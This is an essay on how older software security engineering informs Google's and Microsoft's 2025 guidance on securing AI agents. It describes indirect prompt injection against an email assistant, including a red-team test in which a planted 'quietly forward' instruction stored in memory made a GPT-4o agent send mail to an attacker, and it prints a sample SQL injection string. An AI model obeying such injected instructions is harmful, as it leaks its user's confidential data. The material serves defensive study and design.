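# How software security engineering shaped Google's and Microsoft's guidance on AI agents

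## The two 2025 documents and the security ideas they assume

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a user's goal. For example, a chatbot that only drafts emails for someone to copy and send becomes an agent when it can open the mailbox and send them itself. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft and Google each published guidance on how agents go wrong and how to secure them. Both companies had long experience securing ordinary software, and much of their guidance uses terms far older than language models.

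Microsoft published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, on 24 April 2025. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI systems to find weaknesses, led the work. The taxonomy lists the ways an agent can fail, gives a sample scenario for each and suggests controls. It uses failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering that lists how each part of a system can fail and what follows. Microsoft's announcement recommended the taxonomy to engineers designing agents, security staff testing them before launch and risk managers, and listed red teaming of Microsoft's own agents first among its sources. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), however, describes the first version as largely forward-looking and based on interviews, threat modeling across the company and early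 operational experience, so many of its entries were predictions.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), dated May 2025, reads more like an argument than a catalogue. It addresses people who build agent products and proposes three principles and a design that combines ordinary software controls with defenses that themselves use AI models. The PDF has the subtitle "An Introduction" and lists all three authors, while Google's research site omits the subtitle and lists only Díaz and Olive. The abstract on that site calls the framework "aspirational", so one should not read the paper as a description of what Google's products already did.

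### How a request passes through an agent

An office worker might ask an assistant that reads and sends her email to "answer everyone who asked about the project this week." Díaz and colleagues divide the handling of such a request into stages, each of which can fail in its own way.

The assistant first takes in her command and its context, here the week's messages. The application then gives the model a single text containing the system instructions (fixed text in which the developer sets out the agent's purpose and limits), her request, the messages and anything relevant from earlier sessions. The model uses this text to work out a plan, perhaps to search the mailbox, open four messages, look up a date in a shared folder and write four replies. It usually plans in a loop. The result of each step goes back into the model, which then picks the next one.

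The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it acts on that text. When the output names the send-email tool with a recipient and a body, this software runs the tool and sends the email. Many agents also keep a memory, so the assistant can recall a month later who runs a project. Finally, the application formats the answer for the screen, and even this step can leak data. If the answer contains an image link with private information in its address, the application may send that information to a stranger's server just by fetching the image.

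All of this can go wrong without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update". The agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material.

### Prompt injection

Suppose one of the week's messages is from a stranger and includes a sentence asking the assistant to forward the latest contract to a certain address. A person can easily tell the employer's request from a line in a stranger's email, but the model receives both in the same run of text. Developers can mark off the parts with delimiters, but Díaz and colleagues concede that current models don't rigorously separate instructions from outside content. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, the assistant looks up the contract and sends it.

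This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives in outside content, as it does here. Microsoft calls the indirect kind XPIA, short for cross-domain prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues consider it potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, because so many agents read outside data and because it can lead to other failures.

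They also tried a version of the attack on an email assistant they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a memory. The attack message looked like a routine query about missing technical documentation, but halfway through was an instruction to "quietly forward" all future replies about code to an outside address. The assistant stored this instruction in its memory. It later received ten harmless emails about internal code, and in four cases it forwarded the correspondence to the attacker. In the other six, it had not consulted its memory. When the researchers changed the system instructions to encourage the assistant to check its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose above 80 per cent. The test shows that the attack works and that a change any developer might make to improve the assistant can make it easier to exploit, but ten emails and one setup cannot give a reliable success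 rate for agents in general.

### From the hostile user to the reference monitor

Security engineers would approach this assistant by writing a threat model, a structured account of what a system consists of, what can go wrong with it and what is done about it. Microsoft's best-known aid for identifying what can go wrong is STRIDE, a 1999 checklist of six threats. The practice of defining threats before designing a system goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported a specialist panel's conclusions to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had protected its machines by keeping outsiders away and clearing everybody inside to the highest level. The panel complained that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment in which any violation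 was an accident. It assumed instead that an authorized user would write programs to take over the machine.

That assumption places the line of defense inside the system. Engineers now call such a line a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. On the Air Force's shared computer, one ran between each user's program and the operating system. For the email assistant, an obvious one runs between what the employee types and what strangers send her, but the application erases it by pasting both into the same text.

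Anderson proposed guarding the boundary with a reference monitor, a check that every access must pass. Whenever a program tries to read a file or run another program, the monitor checks the request against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the monitor, the system invokes it for every access, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. He then applied these conditions to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the system lifted that limit for most of the operating system's own code, even when that code was working on a user's behalf. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to test completely. A large language model is much further from meeting the size condition,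 which is a good reason not to let the model alone decide whether an email may be sent.

Anderson was also skeptical of tiger teams, the forerunners of today's red teams. Every tiger team he knew of had broken into its target, but he pointed out that if one had failed, the owners still would not have known whether their system was secure. Likewise, a red team that finds no flaws in an agent has not shown that the agent is secure.

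### Less access, more layers

A reference monitor enforces whatever permissions have been granted. If the assistant may send email, the monitor allows a message containing the stolen contract as well as legitimate replies. The standard guidance on how many permissions to grant comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces its advice to a list of five principles that Saltzer drew up in 1974 from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system. The tutorial lists eight principles. One, complete mediation, requires an authority check on every access and so restates Anderson's second condition. Another is that designers should refuse access by default and grant it case by case.

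The most influential of these ideas is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. An assistant that only summarises the inbox doesn't need a tool for sending mail, and without one it can't obey an injected order to forward the contract. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the rule mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. This reasoning matters for agents because it applies whether the assistant is under attack or has merely confused two people called Mike. The rule gives less protection when the assistant's job is to answer mail, because that job requires reading documents and sending messages, and a thief needs the same two abilities.

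This is why defense in depth is appealing. It uses several independent protections so that the failure of one does not expose the system. For the email assistant, these might be a filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail, a short list of tools, and a rule that the employee must confirm any message with an attachment going outside the company. Independence is hard to achieve. If the filter is a language model, a cleverly worded email may get past both the filter and the assistant in the same way. Díaz and colleagues make defense in depth the core of Google's approach, and they want both rule-based and model-based layers because they think neither is sufficient alone.

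### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it doesn't address on whose behalf the program uses that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this problem from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write in the directory that held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

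No check had failed. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and Hardy thought the fault was that it had no way to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The email assistant fits this description well, because it has a right to the contract and the stranger, who doesn't, gets the contract by asking it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the software security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to AI agents and recommends his remedy, the capability. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and permits its use. With capabilities, the compiler would have used a token from the customer to write the debugging output, and the customer had none for the billing file.

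The analogy is good, but the remedy only partly applies. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for different purposes, and its programmers knew which authority each required but lacked a way to express it. In the email assistant, the model may not be able to tell which sentences came from its user, so it may use the wrong capability token. Capabilities could still limit the harm, for instance if a token permitted only a reply to one correspondent.

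### What counts as a security failure

Security engineers usually define their subject by three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the system works when its users need it). Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier sorted violations into unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and named Anderson as one of the specialists who found these categories useful. Bryan and colleagues define a security failure of an agent as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

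The 1975 categories all involve an intruder, who may be an otherwise legitimate user. The email to the wrong Mike breaches confidentiality without an intruder. Both companies noticed this gap and addressed it differently. Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft put misread instructions under a separate heading, safety, which covers harm to users or society. Díaz and colleagues at Google use a single term, rogue action, for agent behavior that is unintended, harmful or against policy, whether or not an attacker caused it.

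### Telling descent from resemblance

Ideas this old are common in security writing, so finding one in a 2025 document proves little about where its authors got it. The best evidence is a link the authors state themselves. Bryan and colleagues write that they grounded their analysis in the red team's experience and in Microsoft's existing frameworks, including the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's mandatory set of security steps for building software. Díaz and colleagues say that they build on established principles of secure software design, in line with Google's 2023 Secure AI Framework, and that their rule on limiting an agent's powers extends traditional least privilege. However, authors can cite a company framework out of courtesy, and a stated link doesn't show how much of the older method survived.

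A shared author or team is weaker evidence. Steven Lipner sat on Anderson's panel in 1972 while working for the MITRE Corporation, and decades later he helped create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle. Christoph Kern wrote about Google's methods for securing web software years before he wrote about agents. But people drop habits between jobs as well as keep them, and shared authorship doesn't show which happened. Whether Kern is credited on Google's agent paper also depends on which version one consults, the PDF or the page on Google's research site.

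Resemblance is the weakest basis for inferring influence. Google's paper proposes a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that checks each action an agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Díaz and colleagues describe it as a chokepoint that intercepts actions before they happen and that engineers can test and audit. This is very close to Anderson's reference monitor, but they never mention Anderson. They may have got the idea from him, from a textbook or from colleagues, or they may have just put the check in the most obvious place. *The Security Principles of Saltzer and Schroeder* repeats a description of the 1975 tutorial as one of the most cited and least read works, and if that is fair, many engineers apply its principles without having read it. A resemblance like this is decent evidence that the guidance on agents belongs to the same tradition, but poor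 evidence that anyone at Google or Microsoft took a particular idea from a particular source.

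## 1999 to 2004: Microsoft makes security a step in writing software

STRIDE first appeared on 1 April 1999 in *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an article in an internal Microsoft journal. The article passed on a recommendation from the company's Security Task Force that every product team check its designs against STRIDE's six threats. Adam Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE* calls the article revolutionary, although it stayed inside the company for more than a decade.

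Each threat breaches a property that people want from a computer system:

| Threat | What happens | Property breached |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | Authentication (knowing who is acting) |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it, because nothing proves otherwise | Non-repudiation (being able to prove who did what) |
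| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable or unusable | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains more rights than they should have | Authorization (limits on what each user may do) |

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished threats from vulnerabilities and attacks. Forged email, for example, is a threat. The vulnerability is that messages carry no proof of where they came from, and an attack is what a malicious intruder does to exploit it. They defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. Most of their examples involve an intruder, but a few are accidents, such as a user deleting sensitive files by mistake.

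### Threat modeling a mail program

The 1999 article supplied the categories and many examples, but no procedure for applying them to a particular design. Microsoft had previously asked developers to brainstorm threats, and its *STRIDE chart* (2007) gave them a chart for getting from a diagram to a set of threats. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the resulting method, "STRIDE per element", as one that non-experts can use.

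One example is an ordinary mail program with no AI, which fetches messages from a server, displays them, keeps them in a file on the user's computer and sends her replies. The team starts with a data flow diagram, which shows how data moves between outside parties, processes and data stores. Here the outside parties are the user and the mail server, which delivers messages from anyone in the world. The mail program is a process, the mailbox file is a data store, and arrows show the flows of data.

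Next, the team marks the trust boundaries. One runs between the server and the mail program, because a stranger can put anything in a message. If several people share the computer, another separates the mailbox file from the other users.

The team then asks which of the six threats apply to each element. Someone could alter, read or block a message on the connection between server and program, so tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply there. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) works through an example of information disclosure between a web server and a browser. The team asks whether it matters that an attacker can read the data in transit. If it does, the team must choose a defense that protects confidentiality, such as encryption, and then move on to the next threat. In the mail program's case, the team encrypts the connection.

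A stranger can forge the address of the user's boss (spoofing), and a real correspondent can deny having sent a message (repudiation). Kohnfelder and Garg used both examples, and for the second they pointed to the lack of message signatures and signature checks. Anyone else who uses the machine can read the mailbox file (disclosure) or alter it (tampering), and a flood of huge attachments could fill the disk (denial of service). They thought it often reasonable to leave a denial-of-service threat unaddressed, as long as the team identified it and explained why.

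The mail program needs the most attention, because all six threats can apply to a process. Suppose it reserves 200 characters of memory for a subject line and never checks the length. A stranger could send a longer one, and the excess would spill into neighboring memory, where the computer might run it as code with all the rights of the mail program. This is called a buffer overrun. Like prompt injection, it turns a stranger's data into instructions, but the programmer knows exactly how long a subject line may be and can prevent the overrun by checking the length.

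Kohnfelder and Garg didn't think elevation of privilege applied to desktop applications, since these rely on the operating system to separate privileged users from ordinary ones. But they warned that an application could expose the operating system to such an attack, for instance by supporting macros, the small programs embedded in Office documents. A team that followed their guidance too literally could therefore have skipped the worst threat to its mail program.

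### From worms to a halt in development

Until 2002, considering the six threats was only a recommendation. In 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer), exploited buffer overruns in the web server in Microsoft's server software, Internet Information Services (IIS). It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to eWeek. Another worm, Nimda, followed within months. Windows XP, released that autumn, soon turned out to have a major flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a feature for finding other devices on a network. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) describes customers' growing anger at Microsoft's security failures.

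On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, emailed all full-time employees to say that Trustworthy Computing was now the company's highest priority. The Register printed the whole memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wanted computing to be as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. He wrote that Microsoft had attracted users by adding features, but that when staff had to choose between a new feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security".

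The memo lists availability, security and privacy as its aims. Microsoft soon organised the programme around four pillars instead. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), a former participant recalls that the executive Craig Mundie proposed security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Failures without an attacker fell largely under reliability, not security.

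Many outsiders doubted that the memo would change much. The Register mocked Gates for holding up improvements to Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, as a good example, because the company had taken years to stop the program from launching malicious attachments automatically. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that Microsoft had habitually patched individual products without rethinking the architecture that left them open to attack. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) called this the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the company's top leadership.

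Microsoft then committed enough engineering time to security to answer some of the doubts. Microsoft (2003) reported that it had ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop development and spend ten weeks on security training, testing and analysis. Other accounts give smaller numbers or a shorter period, but Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) also reports that work on the next server product, Windows Server 2003, nearly stopped.

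Windows Server 2003 was nearly finished, with test versions already running at some customers' sites, when the engineers searched it for flaws. They began with threat models, which they used to decide which code to examine most closely. According to Microsoft, threat-model analysis turned up half of the bugs found in this "security push". The engineers also removed Universal Plug and Play, which a server doesn't need, and switched off or restricted more than 20 services, including IIS. Previously, Microsoft had tended to switch on any feature a customer might want.

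### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not routinely stop work for ten weeks, so Steven Lipner, a veteran of Anderson's 1972 panel, and his colleague Michael Howard helped turn the push into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates its launch to July 2004. He presented the SDL at a conference that December, and he and Howard updated the paper the following March as *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005).

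By then Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for any software that handled personal or sensitive data, ran inside an organisation or connected to a network. Howard said this covered about 90 per cent of the company's products (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*). Lipner and Howard gave a game for very young children as an example of exempt software, though even that was not allowed to weaken the security of the computer it ran on.

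A new version of the mail program would pass through six phases. In the requirements phase, the team sets its security goals and gets an adviser from a central security group, whom Microsoft calls a "security buddy". In the design phase, the team must write a threat model for each component, listing the assets to protect, the ways to reach them, the threats to each and the likelihood of harm, and then choose countermeasures. It also lists everything an attacker could reach, called the attack surface, and gives each part of the program the least privilege it needs. In the implementation phase, programmers follow coding standards, review one another's code and scan it with tools that detect known mistakes. They also use "fuzzing" tools, which feed the program malformed input, such as thousands of broken messages, to see whether it fails.

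Verification, the fourth phase, repeats the 2002 security push on a smaller scale. Lipner and Howard admit that the push originally came at this stage by historical accident, but they kept it there because reviewers can then check the finished code, including code carried over from previous versions.

The Final Security Review follows, two to six months before the software is complete. The central security group conducts it so that the developers don't judge their own work. The reviewers question the team, recheck bugs that it dismissed as having no security impact, and see whether flaws recently reported in similar products also affect this one. For a major release, they also commission penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the software. Lipner and Howard write that the review can't find every remaining flaw and isn't simply pass or fail. If it uncovers a pattern of flaws,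 the team should fix them and also return to the phase in which it missed them, perhaps to improve its training or tools.

The sixth phase, support and servicing, begins after release. Lipner and Howard expected software always to ship with some vulnerabilities and people to invent new attacks, so each team had to be ready to assess reports, issue fixes and find out how each flaw had got into the release. For example, if the scanning tools had missed the mail program's flaw in handling long subject lines, the team would correct both the program and the tools.

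This process requires a way to decide which flaws must delay a release. The 2005 paper describes "ship criteria" that software has to meet. The SDL's main tool for this became the bug bar, a written scale that grades each kind of flaw as critical, important, moderate or low and sets the grade at which a team may not ship without a fix. A flaw that makes a mail program run a stranger's code as soon as a message arrives is far above the bar, while one that makes the program crash on a malformed message and restart without losing data may fall below it. Because the threshold is agreed in advance, a team close to its deadline has less room to argue that its own bugs are harmless. Microsoft later wrote a bug bar for machine learning too.

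### What the vulnerability counts showed

The 2004 paper supported the SDL with counts of security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it fixes flaws. In a post for Microsoft that spring, Howard had already published figures for the same three products:

| Product | Periods compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server | First 320 days on the market: Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
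| SQL Server 2000 (database) | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 (mail server) | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures include only bulletins rated critical or important. Microsoft hadn't used its four-level scale when Windows 2000 came out, so its staff later regraded the older bulletins. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) answered critics of this comparison by explaining that the same rules now applied to both products, but the company was still rating its own flaws.

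The improvement looked smaller over longer periods. The drop from 40 bulletins to nine was 78 per cent. For the full first year, Microsoft (2005) reported 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities. Over the first two and a half years, according to Microsoft, vulnerabilities fell from 84 to 49, or about 42 per cent. These figures are not strictly comparable, since one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, but the first figure alone makes the improvement look too large.

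The SQL Server and Exchange comparisons are weaker, because both are between versions of the same product. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) describes a common assumption in models of vulnerability discovery, that people find the easy flaws soon after release and the rest more slowly. If this assumption is right, the counts would have fallen somewhat even without the SDL.

According to Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, Lipner told the 2004 conference that Microsoft graded itself by counting the flaws outsiders reported because it had no control over those reports and so couldn't fudge the numbers. But the count depends on how hard outsiders look. It also omits flaws that nobody has reported and, as Lipner and Howard point out, flaws that threat modeling prevented.

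The counts also can't show which part of the process worked. Windows Server 2003 had better-trained programmers, new scanning tools, a redesigned web server and fewer services running, all at once. Howard (2003) observed in *Development Impacts of Security Changes in Windows Server 2003* that a bug in a service that is switched off is much harder to exploit. This benefits customers, but it doesn't mean the code has fewer bugs. Lipner and Howard were inconsistent about how much they had proved. They called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the SDL improved security, but wrote a few pages later that experience demonstrated the SDL was passing its ultimate test.

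Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* called on Microsoft to reveal more about how well the process was working. Defending its record on Windows Vista, Microsoft replied that vulnerability counts, though flawed, were the only concrete metric it had. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) said of the 2002 halt, "It didn't work." The editorial concedes that worm attacks slowed, but objects that administrators still had to install patches constantly. That verdict seems too harsh. Microsoft didn't deliver the software Gates hoped for, so secure that customers would never have to think about it, but far fewer serious flaws in a server's first year is still a worthwhile result.

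### The habits and their critics

The SDL taught Microsoft engineers to look for flaws before writing code. Microsoft's central security group ranked threat modeling as the most valuable part of the process, though Lipner and Howard note that this was the staff's opinion, not a measurement. They also wrote that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". Anderson's panel had made a similar argument about tiger teams.

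A design review, however, can only examine what is in the design. If the team leaves an old import feature out of its diagram, checking every element against the six threats won't reveal a flaw in that feature. Kohnfelder and Garg knew that their list didn't cover every danger. They described the rogue administrator, against whom they thought software could do very little, and "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, deliberately or not. STRIDE handles such cases badly because the harm comes from a part of the system that everyone has agreed to trust. They proposed writing these threats down anyway, explaining which ones the product didn't address, and relying on policies and procedures for those.

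The case for a fixed list is that most programmers aren't security experts. Shostack recalls in *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* that threat modeling in 1999 was work for experienced professionals with plenty of time. Microsoft needed thousands of ordinary developers to do it, and a chart and a diagram gave them a place to start. The Microsoft consultant who wrote the 2012 post reported finding insecure designs in every customer project where he built threat models. This is decent evidence that the method finds problems, but he was an expert, and nobody knows how many problems he missed. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) still teaches the method to students.

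Microsoft also taught its staff to think like attackers. This works well for buffer overruns, which rarely do much damage until someone exploits them on purpose, but less well for accidents, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong Mike. The 1999 definition of a threat was broad enough to include this mistake, but Lipner and Howard described the SDL as a process for software that must "withstand malicious attack". The focus on attacks did little harm in a mail program, because the user chose the recipient and could check the name before clicking Send.

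Making security a condition of release also created the risk that teams would aim to satisfy the process and forget its purpose. A panel at the 2004 conference, which included Lipner, debated this problem in two other schemes. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products, and the Capability Maturity Model grades how consistently an organisation follows its own procedures. One panelist observed that a company whose procedure was never to check for buffer overruns could still earn the model's top grade by following it. The panel answered no when asked whether there was any scientific evidence that such processes improve security.

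The SDL protected against empty compliance better than either scheme. An independent group reviewed each product, and Microsoft checked its results against flaws reported by outsiders, whose findings didn't depend on a team's paperwork. But the second check works only after release and takes months or years to produce useful numbers. A team building a new kind of product has no record of reported flaws and must rely mostly on the quality of its threat model.

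### The Secure Future Initiative

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. That November Microsoft began another company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then told employees to choose security whenever it competed with another priority, almost exactly as Gates had in 2002.

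This failure differed from the ones that had led to the SDL. Lipner and Howard designed the SDL for products that shipped in versions, with a review before each release. By 2023 Microsoft was running cloud services that changed constantly, and protecting a signing key depended as much on how its staff operated those services as on how they had written the code. The initiative therefore kept the SDL's principles "secure by design" and "secure by default" and added "secure operations". In March 2024 Microsoft also revised the SDL, replacing checks at fixed points with continuous ones, and it has since adapted the process to AI systems.

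## 2009 to 2021: Google tries to remove whole classes of flaw

Microsoft's SDL put each product through its own threat model, tests and final review. Google reviewed its products too, but its security engineers came to rely more on the tools and platforms that all its programmers share. If a platform makes a certain mistake impossible, engineers don't have to look for it in hundreds of products.

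### Aurora and BeyondCorp

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems, an incident later known as Operation Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers appeared to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but no message text.

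Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, recalled that security at the time was often "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Companies put strong defences around their internal network, and an intruder who got past them could go almost anywhere. Google responded with BeyondCorp, an internal programme under which being connected to the company's network was no longer a reason to trust anyone.

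*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes an engineer opening Google's code-review site from a coffee shop. Her request first reaches an access proxy, a server that handles requests to every internal application. Her laptop presents a certificate, a digital credential that Google issues only to machines in its inventory. The proxy has not yet identified her, so it sends her to a sign-in page, where she proves her identity in two ways and receives a short-lived token.

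The proxy then checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that her laptop is in good standing and that both have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, it refuses the request. A laptop that has missed recent updates may drop to a lower trust level and lose access. The proxy repeats the checks on every request, much as Anderson's reference monitor had to check every access. The same checks apply when she is at her desk, because the network in Google's buildings gives her laptop hardly any more privilege than the coffee shop's does.

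Google introduced this slowly. Software on each device first recorded which traffic the new rules would have blocked. Google then turned on blocking only on devices where more than 99.99 per cent of traffic had complied over 30 days. Users could turn it off if it interfered with their work.

The industry calls this approach zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a set of principles under which an organisation trusts no account or device merely because of its location or owner. The organisation also assumes that an attacker is already inside. Walker credits BeyondCorp with pioneering the concept, but Rose and colleagues trace it to earlier work at the US Defense Department and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against relying on network location. John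 Kindervag coined the name while at the research firm Forrester.

Aurora was probably one reason among several for BeyondCorp. Walker drew the connection only twelve years after the attack. Ward and Beyer didn't mention Aurora in 2014, and justified BeyondCorp by the spread of mobile work and cloud services and by unspecified experience at Google. But Google said in its 2010 disclosure that it had already improved its architecture because of the attack.

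Zero trust checks who is making a request and from which machine, but not whether the request is a good idea. If a stranger's email tricked an AI assistant working on the engineer's laptop under her account, the assistant's requests would pass the same checks as her own.

### A database query that a user can rewrite

Google's other major effort addressed flaws in its web application code. The clearest example is SQL injection, named after SQL, the language programs usually use to query databases.

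Suppose a webmail service keeps everyone's messages in one database and lets each user search her own mail by sender. The programmer builds the query by joining fixed text to whatever the user types in the search box. When Alice searches for "bob", the database receives this:

```
SELECT subject, body FROM messages
WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'bob'
```

The query asks for messages that belong to Alice and came from Bob. The quotation marks show the database where each value begins and ends. Now suppose Alice wants to read other people's mail and types `x' OR '1'='1` in the box. The service joins the pieces as before:

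```
SELECT subject, body FROM messages
WHERE owner = 'alice' AND sender = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the value early, so the database treats the rest of what Alice typed as part of the command. SQL applies AND before OR, so the query selects every message where either the message belongs to Alice and came from x, or 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so Alice gets every message in the database. The service is a confused deputy here, because it has the right to read everyone's mail and she doesn't.

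An honest user can trigger the same flaw by accident. If she searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the value after the O, and the database rejects the rest as invalid.

The programmer could try to filter out suspicious input, but would have to anticipate every trick and would still need to let O'Brien through. A parameterized query avoids the problem:

```
SELECT subject, body FROM messages
WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?
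```

The service sends this text to the database and supplies the two values separately. The database works out the command's structure from the text alone, so nothing in a value can change it. It looks for a sender whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1`, finds none and returns nothing. A search for O'Brien now works too, and nobody has to judge whether an input looks malicious.

SQL injection remained one of the most common flaws in the industry even though parameterized queries were standard advice long before Google wrote about them. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, explains why by stating the goal as an invariant, a property that must always hold, even under attack. The invariant is that wherever a program queries a database, and whatever the input, the text of the query comes only from trustworthy pieces. Advice to programmers can't guarantee this, because in a large program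 somebody will eventually forget it and the reviewer may miss the mistake.

Google enforces the invariant with types, the categories into which a programming language sorts values. The functions that Google's programmers use to query a database accept only a special type of query, not ordinary text. A programmer can build such a query only from trusted pieces, such as text written into the program itself. If she joins a search term to a query by mistake, the compiler rejects her program before the flaw can reach a user.

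### From queries to web pages

Kern had described this way of working ten years earlier in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), which deals with cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone gets a website to deliver a malicious script to another user's browser. Kern's example is a photo-sharing site that notifies users when somebody invites them to view an album. An attacker puts a script in his album's title. The site copies the title into the notification unchanged, and the victim's browser runs the script, which can then do anything on the site that the victim can.

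The usual remedy is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes, so the browser displays the title instead of executing it. But the right treatment depends on where the text will appear. Escaping is enough for an album title but not for a link, because a web address that begins with "javascript:" makes the browser run whatever follows as code.

A large application can have hundreds or thousands of routes by which text reaches a page. To check one, a reviewer may have to trace the text back through several programs and a database that holds both trustworthy and untrustworthy material. Kern had earlier advised training programmers and reviewing their code. In his experience this helped, but it couldn't give much confidence that a large application was free of such flaws.

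Google's solution was to treat all ordinary text as untrusted. The system that assembles web pages escapes this text as its position on the page requires, and programmers can't switch this off. Escaping would ruin the formatting of a user profile that may contain fonts, colors and links, so Google created a type called SafeHtml for text that is safe to insert unchanged. A sanitizer first strips out anything in the profile that could run as a script, and the program then labels the result SafeHtml. Security experts have to examine only the sanitizer and the few lines that apply the label, instead of the whole application. Automated checks stop programmers from calling the browser's risky functions directly.

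One of Google's largest applications adopted this approach in early 2013. Its developers recorded 31 cross-site scripting bugs in 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014, all before January 2014. A second large application, still partway through the change, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these figures anecdotal, because training and the size and complexity of the code also affect the number of bugs. Google also counted its own bugs, as Microsoft had. But the evidence that the approach reduced bugs is stronger than it was for Windows Server 2003, because Google's tools now reject the exact mistake that causes them.

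By 2024, Kern wrote, Google had "all but eliminated" the risk of cross-site scripting and SQL injection in web applications built on its main internal frameworks. Google's security engineers had once found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in a single large application such as Gmail, but they now put the yearly total for all applications built on the frameworks in the low single digits. Some of the remaining risk came from old code that Google had exempted from the rules.

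*Securing the Tangled Web* acknowledges that experts can miss a bug in the sanitizer or the page-assembly system, that programmers can use unusual language features to get around the types, and that a few rare kinds of cross-site scripting need other defenses. Converting an old program can also take a lot of work. Still, the results seem to justify Google's belief that a company can get rid of a whole class of flaw, at least for flaws of this kind.

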